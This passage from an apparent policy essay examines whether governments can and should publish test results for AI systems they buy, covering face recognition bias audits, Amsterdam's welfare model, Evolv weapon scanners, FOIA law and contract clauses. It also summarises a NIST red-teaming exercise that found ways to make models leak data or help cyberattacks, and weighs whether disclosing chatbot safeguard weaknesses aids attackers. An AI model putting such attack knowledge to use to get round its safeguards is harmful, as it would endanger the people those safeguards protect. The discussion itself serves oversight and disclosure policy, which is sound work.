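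The inspectors' figures, as CaraComp relays them, suggest that the police did not go back to the stricter setting after publication. Forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted matches as the leaked documents did, the average could not have been that high with nearly four months at 14%.

### A published result applied to the wrong product

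Essex Police uses a different kind of face recognition, with software from the company Corsight that scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. In its impact assessment, the force said it would set the minimum score at "0.6 or above" so that false alerts would fall evenly across groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from NPL's published test of another company's product. Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable, so the figure was no evidence that Corsight's software would treat groups evenly.

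Essex paused its scanning after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. Its last listed deployment was on August 26, 2025, and the public learned of the pause in March 2026 from an ICO audit. It is unclear whether the criticism caused the pause.

By then there were two proper tests of the Corsight software, and Essex published both. NPL, using the same volunteers' photos as before, measured a success rate of 89% and found no significant differences by sex or ethnicity. Researchers from the University of Cambridge paid actors to walk past the cameras in a real deployment setting. The system recognized only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, and it did better with men than with women, and better with Black participants than with those of other ethnicities. False alerts were extremely rare in both tests.

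Publishing only the NPL laboratory figure would have been accurate but misleading, because a buyer would have expected the system to find nine people in ten. The Cambridge figure is closer to what a police force would get, because that test used moving actors in realistic conditions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. The city designed the model to be fair, and it used 15 characteristics of an applicant that did not include nationality, sex or age. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, which MIT Technology Review published in June 2025 with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

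Amsterdam's first tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can stand in for it. After the developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, the gap shrank. But in a 2023 pilot on about 1,600 real applications, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the project that November.

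Amsterdam had given the reporters unusual access to Smart Check, including the model itself and enough data to check the bias tests. But the city had decided in advance to run a pilot that the model could fail. It dropped the model about a year and a half before the articles appeared, because of the city's own test results, so publication didn't protect applicants from it.

The published figures show other cities, many of which face the same temptation, that a model can pass a bias test on old cases and fail on new ones. There is little evidence so far on whether another city has changed its plans as a result. Disclosure may also have put Amsterdam at a disadvantage, since a city that opens its files attracts articles about its failure that it could have avoided by keeping quiet.

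### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from everyday objects such as phones and keys. Schools, stadiums and hospitals have bought them. In 2021 a sports-venue safety center at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner by having people carry weapons through it. The resulting report had a public version and a confidential one.

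The BBC reported in 2022 that, according to the confidential version of a test report, Evolv's scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. The public version left this out. IPVM, a research firm that covers the security industry, had obtained correspondence about the report and accused Evolv of taking part in the editing. Evolv said it would be irresponsible to publish details of what a scanner misses.

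Twenty-four walk-throughs are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but enough to show that the scanner often missed large knives. On October 31, 2022, a student at a high school in Utica, New York, stabbed another with a knife that he had carried past an Evolv scanner, which the school district had installed that year. Nobody can know whether the district would have chosen differently after reading the full report, but the omitted result concerned the kind of weapon that got through. Schools needed only one sentence stating that the scanner does not reliably detect large knives, not the whole test file.

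New York City tried the scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. The police released the results in a short statement that October. They had scanned 2,749 people at 20 stations over 30 days. The scanners raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

Only 4.3% of the people scanned set off a false alarm, but 118 of the 130 alarms, or 91%, were false, so an officer responding to an alarm would nearly always be stopping someone without a weapon. Readers could calculate both percentages because the police released the counts. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, called the pilot a failure.

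The statement couldn't show how many weapons the scanners had missed, because the police did not know what people carried when no alarm sounded. Measuring that requires testers to carry weapons through the scanners, as they did in Mississippi. A buyer therefore needed both the subway figures and the edited report, because each contained information the other lacked.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Evolv in November 2024. The FTC had accused the company of making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items, and cited the Utica stabbing in its complaint. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts. This is the clearest practical benefit to customers in any of these cases, and it required a regulator with legal powers.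 The settlement came about two years after the press coverage and the stabbing.

### NIST's unpublished red-teaming study

In October 2024, NIST helped run a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Will Knight described it in the August 2025 Wired article *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*. Teams of researchers attacked several AI products, including Meta's language model Llama and a tool for making video avatars. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data or helping with a cyberattack.

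NIST wrote up the exercise but had not published the report when Wired's article appeared. People familiar with the matter told Wired it was one of several NIST documents on AI held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One source said it had already become very difficult to publish papers under President Biden. These accounts come partly from unnamed people, and other explanations are possible.

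Withholding this report probably did a different kind of harm than in the Evolv case. No agency was using the exercise to choose between these products, and the companies taking part could learn about their own faults directly. But the teams had also tried out NIST's list of AI risks, which the agency encourages others to use, and found some of its categories too vaguely defined to be useful in testing. Other testers using the list had no way to learn this. NIST could have published this criticism without revealing any working attacks. The public found out about the exercise only because participants talked, so there may well be similar studies that the public doesn't know about.

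### How much these cases prove

The cases are a poor sample because reporters write about a test when it has a striking result or when someone has hidden it. Routine tests that an agency published and nobody read don't make the news, and results that stay secret leave no public record. Only Raji and Buolamwini's study has a comparison group.

Officials also sometimes act on bad results before they are published, so not every change that follows a test is an effect of publication. Amsterdam abandoned its model and the Home Office bought a new algorithm before the public saw any results. The UK police also acted on a private result when they raised the minimum score in September 2024, but they reversed the decision within weeks, when the only people in a position to object were those who wanted more leads. If the ICO had known, it could at least have asked for the reasons. This supports telling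 a regulator early more than it supports publishing early, although publication would also have informed the regulator.

The companies named in the face recognition audits could fix the problem by improving a product they wanted to improve anyway, and their customers could compare them with rivals. The UK police had to give up potential matches to reduce bias with the software they had. Bad publicity seems less likely to lead to a fix when the fix requires the agency to give up something it values, though a few cases can't establish this.

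Sometimes publication has had little visible effect. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that police on London's railways spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition, yet use of the technology in London kept growing. In January 2026, a month after publishing the NPL test, the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more face-scanning vans, bringing the total to 50, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The vans don't search the custody database, so the bias finding did not apply to them directly, but the disclosure did not make the government more cautious about face recognition in general.

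The government announced stricter rules and an independent watchdog in November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The NPL test may have strengthened the case for a watchdog, but it did not start the process, because the Home Office was already consulting on new rules when it released the results. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes how the consultation included a link to the test results.

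Readers can also misread a published result. In its article on Cognitec's outdated software, Biometric Update listed older people among the groups with higher error rates. NPL had found the opposite, with a false match rate of 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for younger groups. A short table of results at the setting the police used would have corrected the mistake, but the Home Office's summary left out which groups the errors affected.

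Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. An agency that tests ten products could give all the vendors their own results on the same day, then publish the results for five products chosen at random and release the rest six months later. If it retested all ten just before the second release, it could see whether the vendors named first had fixed more faults than the others. Buyers would wait longer for half of the results, so the agency should warn them at once about any dangerous fault.

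## What vendors can keep confidential

When an agency wants to publish test results, the vendor may object that they are confidential. US law protects much of what a vendor gives the government, such as technical documents and the vendor's own test reports, but vendors have a much weaker case for keeping scores confidential when the agency measured them itself.

### What US law protects

Exemption 4 of FOIA lets an agency withhold trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and was "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies.

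Courts usually define trade secrets narrowly in FOIA cases, as commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices for making a product. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, the definition covers drug formulas and technical blueprints but not general facts about how a product performs. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that decides many FOIA cases, held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets. By the same reasoning, an AI model's error rate on benefit applications could not be a trade secret, though its weights (the numbers it learned in training) could be.

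Most disputes are about confidential commercial information, a much broader category. Before 2019, a company that had to give the government information usually had to show, to keep it confidential, that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to get in future. The Supreme Court dropped that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media, a case about a newspaper's request for data on how much each store took in food stamps. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is essential.

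This change made it easier to withhold vendors' documents. Varadarajan (2024) argued in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* for limiting the exemption, because companies' records can reveal safety risks and show whether agencies are overseeing those companies properly. A 2016 amendment to FOIA limits it somewhat by letting agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In 2022, the federal appeals court in New York held that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the company's commercial or financial ones.

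FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records, but the Trade Secrets Act requires it to withhold protected business information unless the law authorizes disclosure. A federal employee who violates the act can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and fired. Courts have long read the act as covering at least as much as FOIA's Exemption 4, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Supreme Court Shakes Up FOIA Exemption for Confidential Information* (2019). An agency therefore usually can't publish a vendor's confidential documents even if it wants to.

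Vendors can also sue to block a release. In Chrysler v. Brown (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing reports on its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that a company can't sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify companies before releasing information that may be confidential, which gives the companies time to sue.

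The D.C. Circuit (2010) considered a lawsuit over the Pentagon's plan to release its findings about quality control at the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. The court refused to approve the release because the Pentagon hadn't adequately explained why the documents would not reveal how the companies build and inspect their products. But it held that Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act does not protect a company from embarrassment alone. A vendor that wants to block the release of a bad test result therefore needs to show that the report reveals something about how its product works.

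### Scores that the government measured

*Food Marketing Institute*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that a court must first decide whether the government obtained the information from someone outside, and only then whether it is confidential. The first question is central for evaluations because the agency produced the score, even though the vendor supplied the product.

The closest precedent concerns hearing aids. From 1955, the Veterans Administration (VA, now the Department of Veterans Affairs) tested samples that manufacturers submitted with their bids. A government laboratory measured properties such as distortion, and the VA used a formula to combine these raw scores into one quality score per model. It told each manufacturer only its own raw scores. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, asked for the raw scores, the quality scores and the formula.

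District Judge Croake ruled in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969) that Exemption 4 covered none of the VA's hearing aid test data. The VA had obtained only the hearing aids from outside. It had produced the data with public money, staff and equipment, and it made no difference that manufacturers had supplied the samples free.

The Department of Justice's guide gives the general rule that information the government generates is not "obtained from a person". But it also cites decisions that applied the exemption to documents government staff wrote. The table lists five decisions from the guide.

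| Decision | What the government produced | Obtained from a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration (1969) | Test scores for hearing aids | No |
| Philadelphia Newspapers v. HHS (1999) | An audit with the agency's own analysis | No |
| OSHA Data v. Department of Labor (2000) | A ratio calculated from figures that employers supplied | Yes |
| Lion Raisins v. USDA (2004) | Inspectors' notes on raisins' weight, color, sugar and moisture | Yes |
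| Flyers Rights v. FAA (2021) | Comments containing an aircraft maker's information | Yes |

The employers' ratio and the aircraft comments are easy to explain, because a reader could have used them to work out figures or designs that a company had supplied. The raisin decision is harder to reconcile with the hearing-aid decision, since government staff measured a company's product in both cases. One difference may be access to the product. Anyone with the right equipment could have tested a hearing aid, as Croake noted when he rejected the VA's argument under the Trade Secrets Act, whereas the raisin inspectors took their measurements during visits to the producers' plants.

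None of these cases involved AI, but they suggest how a court might treat an AI test. An agency that questions a commercial chatbot through the same interface as any paying customer is in nearly the same position as the VA, so the scores are very probably the agency's own information. An agency that tests an unreleased version or reads the vendor's internal logs is closer to the raisin inspectors. Its report could well contain information that Exemption 4 covers, especially if a competitor could use the report to infer how the product works.

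How an agency runs a test affects whether it can publish the result. If the agency gives the vendor test data and collects the results, the scores come from the vendor, which can more easily claim they are confidential. Testing by an outside laboratory raises a similar problem, because courts have applied the exemption to reports that one company prepared for another, even with some government supervision. An agency that hires a laboratory should state in the contract that the results belong to the government.

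A vendor also has to show that the information is commercial. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington held that damage to a company's reputation did not make information commercial, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough on their own. A low safety score may therefore not count as commercial information, even if disclosing it would reduce the vendor's sales.

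The Trade Secrets Act leaves some doubt about whether agencies can publish test results, even when Exemption 4 does not apply. The Act covers information that officials learn through an "examination or investigation", and a vendor could argue that this includes them. Croake rejected that argument in the hearing aid case. Congress could remove the doubt by authorizing agencies to publish their results. An OMB memo might not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in the Chrysler case that a regulation authorizes disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it.

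### Staff advice, bids and test questions

Exemption 5 protects the government's own interests rather than the vendor's. It covers memos and letters within or between agencies that a private party couldn't obtain in a lawsuit, including advice that staff give before a decision, so that they can be candid. It generally doesn't protect facts unless releasing them would reveal the advice. Croake held that the hearing-aid scores were facts because they were objective measurements, and that a mathematical formula was not a recommendation.

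GSA's unpublished report on Grok might contain both test results and advice. GSA would have a good case for withholding a recommendation about whether to offer the model, but a poor one for withholding a table of failure rates. The leaked sentence about "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" is somewhere in between, because it is the testers' interpretation of their numbers. GSA would also struggle to withhold its final decision on Grok, or the reasons it adopted, on this ground, because they are no longer advice.

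Exemption 5 also protects some commercial information that the government generates while awarding a contract. The Supreme Court recognized this protection in Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill (1979), reasoning that early disclosure could weaken the government's bargaining position. That reason no longer applies once the government awards the contract.

Other laws protect the bidding process. Before an award, officials may not disclose bids or source selection information, which includes technical evaluations and rankings of the competitors. Afterwards, a losing bidder can usually get a debriefing that covers its bid's weaknesses and the overall ratings of both it and the winner, but not a point-by-point comparison.

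Another law exempts bidders' proposals from FOIA unless the agency made them part of a contract. FOIA's Exemption 3 gives effect to secrecy rules of this kind in other statutes, and the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists those that courts have accepted. But scores that the agency obtained by running a bidder's product differ from a proposal because the bidder didn't write them, and there is less reason to withhold them after the award.

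The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, but the exemptions don't cover them well. An agency may want to reuse a sequestered test set, which it keeps from vendors so that they can't tune their products to the questions. According to the Department of Justice's *Protecting Intrinsic Commercial Value*, Exemption 4 can't cover information generated inside an agency, even if it was expensive to produce, but Exemption 5 might.

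In the hearing-aid case, Croake found that no exemption covered the VA's formula but let the VA withhold it because he accepted that, if it were disclosed, manufacturers would design hearing aids to score well, leaving the VA with less variety. He also let the VA withhold the overall quality scores, because patients might assume the top-rated hearing aid was the best one for them. Consumers Union's appeal ended without a ruling on either point. Most courts have since held that they can't let an agency withhold a record for the public's good if no exemption applies, so an agency shouldn't count on a court letting it withhold its benchmarks for similar reasons.

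### The Protect Democracy case

A 2026 lawsuit shows how the government can combine exemptions. It concerns the review of AI models before developers release them, but several of the same legal arguments would arise for models that agencies buy.

In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records on the White House's voluntary framework for these reviews. It wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On September 1 the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other bodies in federal court in Washington (*Complaint*, 2026). It narrowed its request later that month.

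On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold every page. It refused despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized the government's index of the records.

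| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (other statutes) and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The use of Exemption 4 is the most relevant to purchases. The government says the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This matters because government officials wrote the 28 messages, so the government does not appear to have obtained the messages themselves from anyone.

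An agency could argue that it can withhold facts from a vendor's documents even when they appear in the agency's own test report. In 2015 a federal court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program, even where the names appeared in the department's own emails. But in 2023 the D.C. Circuit found that the Justice Department hadn't shown how its contractors' names were commercial information. The argument would work for the vendor's facts, but not for scores that the agency measured.

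Combining exemptions also makes a refusal harder to overturn. The 28 messages stay secret if any one of the three exemptions covers them in full, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three. The government also claims that Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, which can remain protected after a decision, so the framework might qualify even if it is a finished policy rather than advice.

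FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government replied that none of the 60 pages contained such a part. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

### Rulings in the European Union and Spain

EU law also protects commercial interests, but an EU body must still release a document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has no such test. The iBorderCtrl case shows that the EU test doesn't guarantee disclosure.

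iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project on border checks. It tried out software that was meant to detect lies from travelers' faces as they answered an animated border guard. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for documents including the project's legal and ethical assessments and its results. The agency withheld many of them to protect the companies and universities involved.

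In 2021 the EU's General Court gave Breyer a partial victory. The agency had to release general discussion of whether such technology is lawful and ethical, but it could withhold information about the partners' particular tools and methods. The court accepted that the public had an interest in the project, but was not persuaded that this interest outweighed commercial confidentiality while the research was under way. It expected the partners to tell the public about the results later. The EU's highest court dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

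This outcome doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the lie detector worked, because that depends on the particular tool. But no government was using iBorderCtrl to decide who could enter the EU. The public interest in disclosure would presumably weigh more for a system that an agency had bought and was using on travelers.

Spain's Supreme Court went much further in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a program that electricity companies use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a nonprofit that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. In 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the specification and test results but not the code. Civio reported that the program was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount.

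Two lower courts refused access to the code, citing intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access. The court placed great weight on the public's need to understand and check automated decisions about social benefits.

BOSCO belonged to the government, so the ruling doesn't mean that a private vendor must reveal its code. The council's earlier order is the better model for purchased AI because it allowed the public to have the test results while the source code remained secret.

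### What contracts can forbid

Some software licenses forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist whose tests of database programs in the early 1980s displeased Oracle. Other licenses allow publication with conditions. Amazon's terms for its cloud services, for example, let customers publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat the test and allow Amazon to test their products in return.

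Federal agencies usually buy commercial software under the vendor's standard license, except where the license conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs. If the license bans publishing benchmark results, the agency would still have to release its scores on request unless an exemption applied, because a license can't override FOIA. But the ban could discourage the agency from publishing them unprompted. The simplest remedy is to remove the ban before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

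GSA has been writing standard terms for AI that address testing more directly. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), gave the government the right to run automated tests at any time with its own benchmarks. The tests would cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor couldn't substitute scores from a different setup. Vendors would have to provide the tools to run the tests.

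The draft made the benchmarks, test data and methods government property and let GSA keep them secret. GSA could give vendors their results to help them repair faults, but didn't have to. The draft neither required nor prohibited publishing the scores. It prohibited the government from disclosing vendors' confidential documents, which could include performance figures and descriptions of known biases, unless a specific legal requirement applied. GSA could therefore publish a bias rate it measured itself but might have to keep the vendor's own figure for the same fault secret.

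GSA revised the draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the government kept its right to test without warning, and would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it took action against a vendor because of biased AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision also exempts trade secrets from the documents vendors must supply. This exemption makes government tests more important, because vendors may refuse to hand over documents that would explain a result.

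Most of the vendors' public criticism was about other terms. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had concerns about limits on open-source AI and rules on ideological bias, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a trade association for contractors, welcomed the clearer protection of vendors' intellectual property but asked GSA to narrow the government's ownership of data (PSC, 2026).

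GSA issued the final version of its AI clause in late September, and it took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government kept the right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. Vendors must also tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or performance. GSA could adopt the clause immediately as a departure from its regulations, and a formal rulemaking with public comments will follow.

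GSA's AI contract clause overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's license, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It should therefore override a license term that stops an agency from running benchmarks. It's less clear whether it overrides a ban on publishing the results, since a vendor could argue that a right to test doesn't include a right to publish. GSA could settle this during the formal rulemaking by adding a sentence that says the government may publish the scores it measures.

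### Tests that hide vendors' names

Agencies sometimes avoid a dispute by publishing results without naming the vendors. GSA did this in a study of remote identity checks, which compare a person's selfie with the photo on their driver's license. Government websites use these checks to prevent people from claiming benefits in someone else's name. The researchers tested five commercial products on 3,991 people and released the results in 2024.

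The researchers labeled the products without naming the companies. Two products treated all demographic groups equally, within the study's margin of error, but one of them still wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine users. Another product rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

The study showed that commercial products differ a great deal and that agencies should test them on different groups before buying. But an agency choosing among the five products couldn't use the study to avoid the one that worked worse for Black users. Someone a website wrongly rejected couldn't find out whether the product had a known problem. The vendors with good results also lost, because customers couldn't tell them from the others.

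Hiding vendors' names also removes most of the public pressure to improve. That pressure may have helped lower error rates after the *Gender Shades* audit. A vendor in an anonymous test can still learn its own result and fix the product, but its customers won't know if it does nothing.

Keeping vendors anonymous makes the most sense when a test depends on vendors volunteering, or when it is too small to support a ranking, as in GAO's test of four chatbots. Neither reason applies to a thorough test of a product that an agency has already bought. The contract can require the vendor to cooperate, and the public can often identify the vendor from the contract announcement.

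One compromise is to name vendors after a fixed period and retest the current versions of their systems. Another is to let each vendor reveal its own result. Vendors with good scores would have a reason to do so, and buyers could then ask the others why they had not.

### Vendors' arguments and the replies

Vendors can reasonably warn that publication will make them less cooperative. Some of the most useful tests need more access than an ordinary customer gets, such as an early version of a model or one with its safeguards turned off. A company that expects a damaging report may refuse to provide it. The VA made a similar prediction about hearing aids, but Croake found no concrete evidence for it. No manufacturer had said it would submit fewer models, and the VA could have bought samples for a modest sum. Developers also keep submitting face recognition programs to NIST, even though it publishes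 their error rates by name.

The warning is more convincing when the government needs access it can't buy. It could promise to protect what the vendor shares while keeping the right to publish its main findings. Some vendors might still refuse, and the government would then have to decide whether the extra access is worth more secrecy.

Vendors also object that published scores mislead, because an agency may have used an old version or poor settings, or tested a task that matters little to other buyers. This is a reason to publish more detail. A score published with the system's version, the test date, the settings and the task is much harder to misread than a leaked sentence, and the vendor can add a reply, as the four developers did in GAO's report. Overall rankings deserve more caution, because they combine results that matter differently to different buyers. An agency can publish scores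 for each task without combining them into a ranking.

A third concern is that competitors could copy a model. If an agency published thousands of the model's answers, a competitor could use them to train its own model to behave similarly. Detailed results might also reveal which filters or outside components a product uses. These are real commercial harms, but an agency can prevent most of them by publishing the scores and withholding the full set of answers. A vendor can't make the same complaint about customers learning that its product is less accurate than a rival's, because competition is supposed to let customers choose on quality.

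Publishing test results can be unfair to companies that agree to testing, since a rival that has never sold to the government has no published failures. Agencies can reduce this problem by testing all serious bidders the same way and stating which products they did not test, but they can't remove it, because governments have no reason to test every product on the market.

Finally, a vendor may have relied on a promise of confidentiality. Breaking such a promise without warning would be unfair, and promises have some legal weight under the Argus Leader test. In its invitation to bid for the 1968 contract year, the VA warned manufacturers that it might lose control over the release of the test data. Croake concluded that releasing the data would not be unfair to them. An agency buying AI can give a clearer warning by listing in its request for bids which results it will publish.

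### Sorting the contents of a test report

A typical report on a purchased AI system contains all these kinds of material. The table sorts it by who has the best claim to it under US law.

| Content | Category | Can the vendor keep it confidential? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, source code and training methods | Vendor secret | Yes |
| Unpublished technical documents and the vendor's own test scores | Vendor secret | Usually |
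| Product version, test date and settings the agency chose | Government finding | Rarely |
| Scores and error rates the agency measured, including results by group | Government finding | Rarely, if the agency had ordinary access |
| The agency's final decision and its reasons | Government finding | No, except for details from the vendor's documents |
| Scores from a test that the vendor ran on the agency's data | Mixed | Often, unless the contract allows publication |
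| The model's full answers to the test questions | Mixed | Possibly, if they reveal how the product works |
| An explanation of a failure that uses the vendor's documents | Mixed | In part |
| The vendor's plan for repairing a fault | Mixed | Usually, apart from the fact that the fault exists |

Agencies may have their own reasons to withhold some government material, such as test questions they want to reuse, staff recommendations or the steps that reproduce a failure. They should state those reasons instead of citing the vendor's confidentiality.

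Agencies can avoid many disputes by writing their own findings and the vendor's confidential information in separate sentences or sections. Suppose a benefits agency finds that a system wrongly rejects 8% of applicants with two surnames, and the vendor's confidential manual shows that a particular name-matching method is responsible. The agency can publish the 8% figure because it measured that itself, but it should put the vendor's description of the method in a restricted annex that only named recipients may read. If the agency puts both facts in one sentence, its lawyers may withhold the whole sentence, and applicants with two surnames won't learn about the problem.

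## When publishing a weakness helps attackers

Even when a vendor has no right to keep a test result secret, publishing it could help someone exploit the weakness it describes, but it could also warn users and speed up a repair. Whether publishing does more harm than good depends mainly on how much detail the agency publishes, what attackers already know, and whether anyone can fix the fault or work around it.

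### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, but people were warned during the Second World War that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to explain when each saying is right. He sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

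| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a little | Public domain: facts that are already widely known | Open source: published code that outsiders can check and improve |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: a warning that both sides could use |

An army can tell its own soldiers where its mines are, so publishing a map of them would help only the enemy. The maker of a popular program can't privately reach everyone who uses it, and outsiders may know how to improve it, so publishing its weaknesses does more good. Government AI falls between these cases because OMB can privately warn federal agencies about a faulty product, but can't privately warn every city that bought it or every person whose case it affects.

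Secrecy also works less well when attackers can keep trying. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a hidden defense to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who gets past it can avoid it next time and tell others where it is. Attackers can often try a computer system repeatedly with little effort, learn from each attempt, and share what they find.

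By this reasoning, secrecy protects some purchased AI systems much better than others. Anyone with an account can try hundreds of prompts on a commercial chatbot and post online the ones that work, so disclosing that its safeguards are weak tells these people little they couldn't soon find out. A traveler trying to fool an airport's face recognition system gets few attempts and risks arrest each time, so a weakness there may stay hidden longer.

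Swire made an exception for surveillance, because an intruder who walks past a hidden camera doesn't learn where it is. Software that selects benefit claims for investigation is similar. Claimants may find out that they are under investigation but not which details prompted it, so publishing those details could help a fraudster a great deal. The agency could still publish how often the software flags honest people, because that rate doesn't reveal what the software looks for.

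Attackers often don't learn of a weakness even when they could. Swire's interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge of new attacks spread surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers followed scripts they didn't understand. A short delay in publishing can therefore be useful even if some experts already know about the weakness.

But Swire also expected government agencies to keep too much secret, because they don't have to compete for customers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effect of disclosure on security as largely separate from its effect on competition. A vendor that expects to lose sales if results are disclosed has a reason to exaggerate the security risk, so an agency should ask it to explain what an attacker could do with the information.

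### Why the balance may be different for AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against simply adopting the disclosure habits of computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing its larger GPT-2 language models for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Critics replied that attackers could easily build such models themselves and that openness would help people prepare defenses. Security experts often make the same arguments about software flaws, where they are frequently correct.

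Shevlane and Dafoe considered whether attackers would have obtained the published knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people will work on it, whether a good solution exists and how hard that solution is to spread.

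A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically, but other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in locks that share a master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which can be harder still to change. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and a company can't easily train its staff to stop recognizing people by their voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

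This conclusion applies only partly to government evaluations. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly considering research that gives people a new capability, whereas an evaluation usually reports that a particular product fails in some way. If the product runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor can change it for every customer at once. But some weaknesses come from the way a model works, and the vendor may only be able to make the resulting failures less frequent.

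A weakness that can't be repaired soon can still be worth publishing if there is a workaround. Like the locks, Evolv's weapon scanners may be slow to fix, because they are physical machines in thousands of doorways and better detection may take a long time to develop. Publishing that they miss large knives would have shown a student what to carry, but schools could have started searching bags the same day. Keeping the weakness secret didn't prevent the stabbing in Utica.

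Publishing a category of weakness probably also helps attackers more than it did in 2020. Someone who lacks the skill to turn a general description into an attack can now ask an AI model for help.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out the benefits of openness other than security. An agency might accept a slightly higher risk of attack so that people can contest decisions about them or find out whether officials ignored a bad result.

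### A worked comparison

Swire's model ranks effects as high or low, without numbers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) noted. Adding numbers makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

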